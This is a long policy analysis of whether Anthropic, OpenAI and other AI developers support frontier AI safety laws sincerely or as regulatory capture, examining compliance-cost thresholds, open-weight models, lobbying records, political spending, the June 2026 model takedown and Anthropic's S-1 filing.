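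| Yearly revenue | $10 million as a share | $2.3 million as a share | Would SB 53's duties for large developers apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.005% | Yes |
| $500 million | 2% | 0.5% | Only just above this line |
| $20 million | 50% | 11.5% | No |

Few businesses could spend half their revenue on compliance, so the critics would be right about the third company if there were no threshold. Under California's threshold, that company pays for a short report at most. The main duties are most burdensome for a company just above the threshold, which would spend about 2 percent of its revenue on them.

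European estimates are lower still. Researchers led by Andrea Renda at the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated in 2021 that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch the quality management system that the proposed AI Act required for high-risk products. Maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the Act, said that compliance for one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000.

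These figures cover products such as recruitment software. Testing frontier models could cost far more, because finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists and sometimes laboratory work. An assumed cost of $10 million is probably more than enough for paperwork and an audit, but may be too low for the testing that Anthropic proposes.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue can also be misleading. A company could enter the FRONTIER Act's large tier with a little over $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year, and compliance costs of $10 million a year would take 60 percent of that. But to qualify, the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the same three years. That averages $333 million a year, and compliance would add only 3 percent to it. Such a company is funded mainly by investors,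 who are unlikely to abandon it over a 3 percent increase in spending. Under Anthropic's framework, the increase would be at most 1 percent for a company that qualified through its spending alone.

The leading developers would pay even less than their size suggests, because they already do much of what these laws require. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, major developers had voluntarily adopted safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that modest bills reflecting industry practice had become law, while the strictest had failed. In Salop and Scheffman's formula, Anthropic's own extra cost, Δc, is therefore close to zero. But Δp, the rise in the market price, would also be small, because a challenger just over the threshold has to recover only about 2 percent of its revenue, and developers below the threshold have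 almost nothing to recover.

Penalties are a less obvious problem for challengers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that lasted a year could bring a penalty of up to $365 million. That is 0.7 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 73 percent for one with $500 million. A court might well impose much less on the smaller company, but its lenders and investors would have to consider the maximum. Anthropic has proposed making fines grow with revenue, which would be better for challengers and worse for Anthropic.

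OpenAI also cites startups' costs as a reason for national rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane warned in July that a patchwork of state laws would divert developer resources, especially at startups and small companies. This argument is weak for frontier safety laws, because a startup that has never trained a model with 10²⁶ operations has no duties as a developer under either California's law or New York's. Large developers would save the most from a single set of rules.

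### From disclosure to licensing

Disclosure rules carry the least risk of excluding rivals, followed by mandatory testing, a power to block releases, and licensing. A disclosure law can't keep out anyone who can afford to write the documents. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are both disclosure laws, though RAISE comes slightly closer to controlling entry because it makes large developers file a statement first.

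Mandatory testing costs more, and it makes a developer depend on whoever does the testing. Anthropic admits a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. If only three or four firms were qualified, they might serve their largest clients first, and a challenger with the money for an evaluation could find nobody to carry it out. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, and says a government agency could eventually do the work itself. Both would help challengers. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier only for very large developers, so a shortage of verifiers would hurt the leaders but not smaller companies.

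Challengers also may not know what a test requires. Stanciuc points out that the federal government's existing rules for reviewing frontier models are secret, and that the only companies that have read them are the incumbents. Publishing the rules, or at least showing them to any developer that expects to need a review, would remove this advantage with little downside.

A power to block releases is a bigger danger to challengers, because even a temporary block can be expensive. To use invented numbers, a challenger that spends $50 million a month would lose $150 million in a three-month delay, 15 times the compliance cost assumed above. A larger developer also loses money from delay, as Dean Ball has explained, but it usually has older models to sell in the meantime.

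Under one of Anthropic's options, an agency could bar a developer from releasing more models after specific violations, including a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that legislators could stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, or make it go to court, as the company's leaked draft bill did in October. This is not licensing, because a developer could release a model without prior approval. But if qualified evaluators were scarce, the rule requiring them could delay a challenger whose model was safe.

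The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is narrower, but it reaches smaller companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. Because the power depends on an imminent danger, it would be poorly suited to protecting incumbents, though a biased secretary could still misuse it for a few weeks at an important moment.

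Under a licensing system, by contrast, nobody may release a model until an official agrees. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a federal bill that came close to this. The bill would have prohibited the release of any covered model, including an open-source one, unless the developer was complying with a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day.

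OpenAI does not ask for anything like this now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reported that Altman was urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approval requirements and fund testing by the Commerce Department. Ball approved of this plan. He thought a civilian agency whose work was mostly unclassified would keep testing from turning into licensing, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

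OpenAI has stopped asking for the sort of rule most likely to exclude rivals. Anthropic supports a power to block, which makes the accusation more plausible against Anthropic than against OpenAI on this point. But the most dramatic use of such a power so far was against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop the company from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The Institute for Law & AI called this a "de facto licensing regime". The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect Anthropic, but it would help a small developer with no contacts in Washington even more.

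### Open-weight models and the people who adapt them

None of these laws and proposals bans open-weight models. Whether they cover one depends first on how much computing power its developer used. Training a model takes roughly

6 × N × D operations

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its open-weight model of December 2024. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of Anthropic's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released that July, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. It would be above Anthropic's threshold but below California's. Developers have trained larger models since, so some newer open-weight models may be above both.

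Disclosure is no harder for open-weight developers above the threshold than for closed ones. SB 53 treats offering a model for others to modify or copy as deployment, so publishing the weights requires the same report as launching a chatbot. Incident reports are harder, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. In California, the 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes wording agreed for New York's law on models that an unaffiliated third party has modified. That wording lets the original developer's report describe the limits of what it knows about the incident. These accommodations are sensible, and the public loses little by them because developers can't report what they don't know.

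Testing could be much more difficult, depending on what the evaluator has to measure. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Suppose two models would, without safeguards, be equally able to help someone make a virus more dangerous. The first runs on its developer's servers, with filters that block such questions and monitoring for suspicious users. The second is open-weight, so anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. The second might fail a test that the first passes. The agency's power to restrict access to a model already in use would also be nearly useless for the second, because its developer can't recall the copies.

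The framework has no provision for open-weight models, although its effect on competition could be greatest there. The omission doesn't prove that Anthropic wants to exclude them. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, removable safeguards would make it more dangerous, and a good test would account for that. But Anthropic would gain customers if open-weight models failed the test, as Eric Miller warned. Legislators should want an independent estimate of how much more dangerous an open release is before they adopt such a test.

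Anthropic also wants covered developers to have official channels for reporting "distillation attacks" to each other and the government. In these attacks, someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers without permission. This is a security problem if the copy lacks the original's safeguards, but it is also a commercial problem for Anthropic, so here too the company's safety argument matches its own interest.

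Lehane writes that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He says that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. Yet in the same essay he predicts that open models will "increasingly approach today's frontier". If he is right, a fixed threshold would gradually cover more of them, and OpenAI's assurance would depend on whether legislators raised the threshold.

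A business that fine-tunes an open-weight model, which means training it further for a particular use, normally needs very little computing power. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model on another billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one forty-thousandth of California's threshold. Adapting a model already above the threshold probably would not make a business a frontier developer. SB 53 counts the original training along with later modifications when it defines a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

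The FRONTIER Act leaves out that phrase. Its definition covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and it also counts the original training run. A court would probably reach the same result as in California, but a small business could not be sure, and the penalty for a missing report is up to $1 million a day. One extra sentence in the bill could remove the doubt. The bill also lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so a company that wanted to open up an older closed model might have to pay for one.

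### Thresholds that change and companies that grow

Critics can reply that a threshold protects small developers only until somebody lowers it, which is a reasonable worry about some of these rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can change them. In SB 53's findings, the legislature refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but adds that smaller companies' models may need additional legislation in future. New York sets its revenue threshold by statute, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. The department could therefore expand the duties without a new vote.

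Anthropic suggests that legislators might eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but the rules could then apply to a company with few staff and little revenue. A critic who accepted every figure in the present framework could still object to this. Legislators could answer the objection by also keeping the revenue and spending conditions, but then the rules wouldn't cover a dangerous model from a small company.

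The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This would suit small developers, and an incumbent that hoped to extend the rules to them later would have little reason to support it. But a fixed computing threshold still becomes easier to reach every year as chips improve. If the price of computing halved, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million instead of $140 million.

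Another objection is that growing companies take on many duties at once when they cross a revenue threshold. California's main duties all apply to a company with $501 million in revenue but not to one with $499 million. Such thresholds can affect how firms behave. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many French firms stayed just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules began to apply.

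An AI developer has less reason to stop growing. If compliance costs $10 million a year and the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $25 million in revenue to cover the cost. A company that doubles its revenue every year would add that much within a month of crossing the threshold. The sudden cost matters more to a company that has stopped growing or has almost no margin. The FRONTIER Act reduces this effect by giving a newly large developer 90 days to publish its safety plan and get its first audit, and by applying the most expensive duties only to the highest tier.

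Customers could also demand compliance from developers that the law exempts. A bank that sees an audit report from Anthropic may ask a small developer for one too. Small software companies already pay for security audits that no law requires, because business customers insist on them. Some evidence from privacy law suggests that regulation can push customers toward large suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied more than 27,000 websites around the time Europe's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. In the short run, the websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors, and the vendors' market became 17 percent more concentrated.

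The European regulation also applied to small vendors, so websites had a legal reason to drop them that a bank would not have under SB 53. But the study suggests that an exemption may help developers less in practice than it appears to. A cheap voluntary certificate could help exempt developers if customers accepted it.

That leaves the well-funded challenger just above the threshold, which bears the largest burden relative to its size. The direct cost is around 2 percent of its revenue, or 1 to 3 percent of its spending, so rivals could not rely on that cost to stop it. It could suffer much more damage if the government blocked one of its models or delayed it for a long time. A legislator worried about this company should concentrate on how the government would block models, how quickly courts would review those decisions, and whether there would be enough evaluators.

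### Measuring the effect on rivals

Share prices could show whether investors expect these rules to hurt challengers. A researcher would run an event study, the usual name for comparing a company's shares with the whole market on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how much the share moves when the market moves. The researcher estimates both from data for earlier months.

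Share prices around two news reports in autumn 2026 could help show whether investors expected federal rules to protect the leading AI companies, since the first report made a law look more likely and the second less likely. On 14 September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election. If investors thought the draft would protect the leading companies, those companies' shares should have risen after the first report and fallen after the second, while smaller developers' shares did the opposite. If investors saw only a cost to the industry, both groups' shares should have fallen and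 then recovered.

Share prices are difficult to use as evidence here. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so even a large change in their AI prospects might hardly move their shares. Many challengers have no publicly traded shares. News of the draft may also have leaked gradually, in which case prices would have moved before either article appeared.

For private companies, a researcher could compare funding instead. She would look at developers that expected to cross a threshold soon and similar ones that did not, before and after a law such as SB 53 passed, to see whether the first group raised less money or raised it on worse terms. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman used a related method to study Europe's data protection regulation and found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones. There may be only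 a handful of AI developers near the line, so one very large funding round could decide the result. The study would be stronger if it covered several countries and laws, and if the researcher published her list of companies before looking at the data.

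## Whether the companies keep their positions when it costs them

A company's behavior when a rule is about to cost it money is better evidence of its motives than its share price. If it only wants to hurt its rivals, it should stop supporting the rule once the rule costs it more than it gains from their difficulties.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have taken positions on several AI safety bills since 2024. Because "capture" could mean either shutting out rivals or weakening the rules, each entry marked "capture" in this table is labelled with the aim. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were not asking for safety rules, so their opposition is no evidence about whether those who did ask were sincere.

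| Date | Who | Position | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Neither |
| Summer 2024 | Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Capture (weaker rules), slightly |
| 23 July 2024 | Anthropic | Would support SB 1047 only with its amendments | Capture (weaker rules), slightly |
| 2 August 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047 | Neither |
| 21 August 2024 | Anthropic | Thought the amended SB 1047 probably worthwhile | Sincerity |
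| 21 August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal rules | Capture (weaker rules) |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Sincerity |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Criticised the RAISE Act | Neither |
| June 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Campaigned against the RAISE Act | Neither |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Asked California to accept other agreements in place of its own rules | Capture (weaker rules) |
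| August 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Lobbied to block state AI laws | Capture (weaker rules) for OpenAI and Google |
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 | Neither |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Welcomed the RAISE Act when the governor signed it | Neither |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Circulated a federal bill that would override state safety laws | Capture (weaker rules) |

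No entry favours exclusion, which is the aim that Sacks and Andreessen allege.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test for catastrophic risks, and the state could have sued them, in some cases before any harm occurred. The state Senate approved the bill 32–1 in May 2024, so the companies could not assume it would fail.

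Most of the large developers opposed the California AI bill. Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, in a letter quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

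In a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would handicap startups and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech". It disclosed that its funds had invested in nearly 100 AI companies. The firm had a point about the $100 million threshold. Several of its startups had raised more than that to train their models, so the bill could have covered well-funded challengers. But the firm also wrote that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill. If SB 1047 would have helped big tech, then Google and Meta had misjudged their own interests, which is possible but unlikely.

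OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August, fifteen months after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. The company now argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, which has the experts on biological and nuclear weapons. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules about such weapons. Preferring federal rules is reasonable, but Congress was nowhere near passing any. The three federal bills that OpenAI said it supported concerned a federal testing institute, computing for researchers and AI education, and none would have required OpenAI to test a model.

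People disagree about whether Anthropic opposed or backed SB 1047. It opposed the July 2024 version and gave the amended one a lukewarm recommendation in August. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company "publicly opposed" the bill. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" but would support it if legislators made all the amendments it had requested. They made many of them, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", though it added that "we are not certain of this".

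The July amendments would have weakened the bill considerably. Anthropic wanted to remove the bill's new state agency, let developers decide what went into their safety plans, and give them 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. The state could have acted before harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The amendments would also have protected fewer whistleblowers. This fits the charge that AI companies bargain to weaken the details of safety rules.

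A company trying to exclude rivals would not have made Anthropic's proposals, though. Anthropic wanted to let the state raise the coverage threshold, which would have freed smaller developers from the bill's requirements, and to exempt businesses that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model. Ten days later, Andreessen Horowitz complained on behalf of startups that the bill had no such spending minimum.

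One amendment was more self-serving. Anthropic asked legislators to delete the bill's requirement that prices for computing power and AI models be uniform. It argued, correctly, that pricing had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes. But uniform prices might have stopped cloud companies from giving large customers the kind of private discount that railroads gave Standard Oil.

Anthropic proposed liability after a harm occurs instead of enforcement beforehand. If a developer's poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would be partly liable even if somebody else had misused the model. Erickson suspected Amodei in 2026 of avoiding this remedy, but Anthropic had asked for it in writing two years earlier. Liability is a limited safeguard because a court can't collect more than the developer owns, and a bad enough catastrophe would cost more than that.

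The August letter is modest evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic sent it while the bill could still become law, and the bill would have exposed the company to lawsuits. Most of the industry opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

Amodei also wrote in August that detailed rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once developers knew which precautions worked. Anthropic asked for mandatory testing a little under two years later. Anthropic had predicted this change, although a critic could call it a reversal.

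### The freeze and the later state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to include a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation in President Trump's tax and spending bill. The freeze would have spared every large developer from laws like SB 53 without requiring anything of them in return. In a New York Times essay on 5 June, Amodei argued for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* also reported the company's opposition. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

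Opposing the president's main bill was a risk for a company that sold to his government. The opposition is also hard to explain as an attempt to keep regulation mild, since a freeze on state laws was the mildest outcome available. It is weaker evidence against the charge that the company wanted to shut out rivals, because a company that hoped to use state laws against its rivals would also have wanted states to be free to pass them.

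In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were instead pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

That month OpenAI also tried to limit SB 53. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to count a developer as complying with California's rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just said it would sign the European code and already worked with the federal testing centre, so it could have satisfied California without doing anything new. Lehane also asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers, which would make no sense if OpenAI wanted the law to shut them out of the market.

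Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, who suspected that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". He pointed out that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for the federal regulation it said it preferred. The article also reports that other opponents of SB 53 were complaining mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. Most industry executives stayed neutral, according to the newsletter Project Liberty.

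Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, five days before the legislature passed it and three weeks before Newsom signed it. By then legislators had dropped a requirement for outside audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed, so supporting it required little sacrifice. The higher threshold would have disappointed a company that wanted the law to hold back smaller rivals, but not one that wanted a mild law. A sincere company might also have endorsed the bill, so the endorsement is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

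New York's RAISE Act was a similar case. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark complained that its definitions were unclear and that it "represents a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Some safety advocates accused him of misdescribing the bill. He may have been worried about small companies, but a large company can also cite them to make its own objections look respectable. Andreessen Horowitz went much further, backing a group that reportedly planned to spend at least six figures against this and other New York bills. The act's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, claimed that the firm's representatives were phoning members of Congress to get them to speak out against it.

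Alston & Bird's *New York Regulates Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) notes that Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December, eight days after Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support, IAPP reported. Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, hoped the two state laws would "inspire Congress to build on them", according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. A company risks little by praising a law that has already passed, especially one that closely resembles a law it already has to obey, though Trump's order may have made such praise slightly riskier.

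Less than a year later, Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden much of both laws. Unlike the 2025 freeze, the draft offered something in exchange, but too little to satisfy safety advocates. It is therefore some evidence for the accusation that Anthropic wanted weaker rules.

### Political spending

AI companies and their investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), opposes strict state AI laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Meta set up a separate committee in California with $20 million.

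On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic's contributions have reportedly reached $40 million. Public First Action is a nonprofit and, unlike a super PAC, generally does not have to name its donors to the Federal Election Commission, so the public depends on Anthropic and the press for these figures.

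The two sides opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Bores was running for Congress. By February Leading the Future had spent more than $1 million against him. In its advertisements, it attacked his former job at the data company Palantir, not his AI law. A group linked to Public First Action planned to spend $450,000 supporting him.

Each of the four explanations for a company's advocacy predicts some political spending:

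- A company bent on exclusion would pay for candidates who wanted expensive rules that reached its smaller rivals. Bores's law applied its main duties only to large developers, so he was a poor choice for this purpose.
- A sincere company would pay for candidates who wanted to reduce the danger, including some who would regulate the company more strictly than it liked. Anthropic's money went to a group whose allies supported the author of a bill that Clark had criticised.
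- A company whose beliefs followed its interests would probably spend in much the same way, but might become less generous towards candidates who threatened its profits.
- A company trying to avert harsh rules would support moderates or pay to defeat the strictest legislators. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores fits this best.

The support for Bores is therefore only weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because Public First Action and its allies choose their candidates and Anthropic may not have had Bores in mind. The money also wasn't much of a sacrifice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $40 million every five hours.

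Brockman's contributions are awkward for OpenAI because its president has paid for a campaign against state rules while the company asks for national ones. Someone can sincerely want a single national law and no state laws, but until Congress passes one, a successful campaign against state laws leaves the companies with no safety rules. Brockman's spending therefore supports the charge that OpenAI wants weaker rules, though he gave the money himself and may not have been acting for the company.

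For Andreessen Horowitz, spending against regulation fits both its principles and its investments, so it doesn't help to distinguish them.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic faced much more serious consequences in its dispute with the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Trump administration wanted it to remove restrictions on military use of its models, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports. The label also threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies, because defence contractors might have had to stop using its models.

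Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case of any of these companies keeping a principle that was losing it business. The publicity may have attracted other customers, but Anthropic could not have known in advance that it would gain more than it lost, so the refusal is evidence that it was sincere.

But the refusal is only indirect evidence about regulation. Anthropic was defending its right to decide how customers used its products, against a government that wanted to make that decision. A company could feel strongly about autonomous weapons and still propose audits because they would burden its competitors.

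### The June 2026 takedown

On 12 June, less than two weeks after Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous models, it used its power over Anthropic again. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had warned them that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could give users access to Fable's hacking abilities. The government then imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

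Amazon had taken its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was following Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little reason to want them offline. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, and a less friendly competitor could have made the same phone call. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research group, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc".

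The takedown had commercial consequences. The following Monday, the Pentagon announced it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune that the dispute would end within 48 hours and another would follow six weeks later. He expected OpenAI to hesitate before releasing its own models. By the autumn, customers were using Fable again, and Mowshowitz listed its data retention terms among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth.

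Anthropic complied with the order and published a statement about it, but kept asking for the government to have the power to block models. It was still proposing such a power to Congress in October, and by December Amodei was asking for a federal law that would go further in other ways. A company that wanted this power to use against its rivals would have had good reason to reconsider after becoming the first company the power was used against.

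Anthropic's position on who should hold the power did harden. In June the company listed a court hearing as one of several possible safeguards, and by October its draft bill required a hearing. The takedown and the Pentagon dispute are both obvious reasons to want that protection.

If Anthropic's interests were influencing its sincere beliefs, we would expect it to continue its support in principle but have second thoughts about an expensive detail. The same behavior also fits a company that wants to avoid harsh regulation. The episode is evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to shut out rivals, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

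### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the filing contains a false statement about something important, or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore had an unusually strong reason to be careful in its S-1, which it filed on 26 October 2026.

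Lansing quotes Anthropic as saying that it had advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors" and, elsewhere, that such rules "would apply to us and could increase our compliance burdens". Anthropic also warned investors, in another passage Lansing quotes, that its political activity could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) focuses on this warning.

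If Anthropic expects to lose from the rules it supports, the accusers are wrong. These passages are only weak evidence that it does, because securities law encourages companies to be pessimistic. Investors sue when shares fall, but hardly any would sue because a company was more profitable than it predicted, so a lawyer preparing an S-1 lists everything that might go badly. Anthropic's lawyers would have warned that audits might be expensive even if the company privately expected audits to drive its rivals out of business. The warnings are therefore almost as likely if Anthropic wants to shut out rivals as if its support for the rules is sincere.

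The same is true of the passage on danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lansing thinks a document that legally has to tell the whole truth was bound to include some such admission, and adds that being open about danger is good publicity.

In another passage, Anthropic complained that regulators had used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it than of "less transparent competitors". A law like SB 53 removes this disadvantage by making every large developer publish similar information. This suggests a selfish commercial reason to support the law, but one unrelated to driving anyone out of the market.

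Mowshowitz found the S-1 more revealing for its tone. In his reading, Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company, so it played down the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. That weakens the claim that Anthropic uses fear to sell its products or shares, since it had every reason to impress investors in the filing and still played down the danger. It also raises a problem for Anthropic's defenders. If the company tells legislators that the danger is urgent and shareholders that it is manageable, it is giving at least one of them an account that suits its own interests.

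He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Yet Anthropic is asking for industry-wide standards on this use of AI, which would restrict the plan it has just described to investors. The standards would also restrict its competitors, so the request would hurt Anthropic only if it is ahead or expects to be.

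Anthropic's voting structure will make its conduct after the share sale easier to interpret, because if the company drops an expensive position, its founders won't be able to say that outside shareholders outvoted them. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to balance its shareholders' profits against "the long-term benefit of humanity".

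### Voluntary commitments

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without such a law, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. Some had already begun to do so. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. That April OpenAI revised its framework for managing severe risks and said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

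Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. The new version dropped that commitment. Anthropic said that pausing alone would not help anyone if less careful developers carried on. It separated the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take.

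Critics reasonably regard this as a broken promise, one that Anthropic had used for more than two years to distinguish itself from its competitors. It shows that there are limits to what the company will sacrifice for safety, but it is poor evidence of why Anthropic wants regulation. A sincere company that could not compete if it alone were careful would give up the promise and ask for a law that bound everyone, and so would a company that wanted to stop paying for precautions while its rivals faced new costs. The weaker promises at OpenAI and Google also show that competition affects safety decisions, which is an argument for binding rules whatever the companies' motives.

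Dean Ball argued in June 2026 that one of Anthropic's safety policies could be described as anticompetitive. A company's own policy can restrict competition without help from the government, and whether it does depends on whom it restricts. If Anthropic denies a dangerous capability to everyone, it loses sales and customers' goodwill. The policy supports the capture accusation if it denies competitors something that other customers are allowed to have, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

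Anthropic has kept at least one commitment that it could have made conditional on its rivals doing the same. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. The evaluators will be an inconvenience and may find things that Anthropic would prefer not to publish, whereas the company could lose its business if it slowed down alone.

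## Coordinated slowing and the request for an antitrust exemption

Anthropic will slow down only if its competitors do too, so it needs some kind of agreement with them. An agreement among an industry's leading companies to improve their products more slowly is usually called a cartel. Of everything the AI companies have asked for, this looks the most like an attempt to escape competition.

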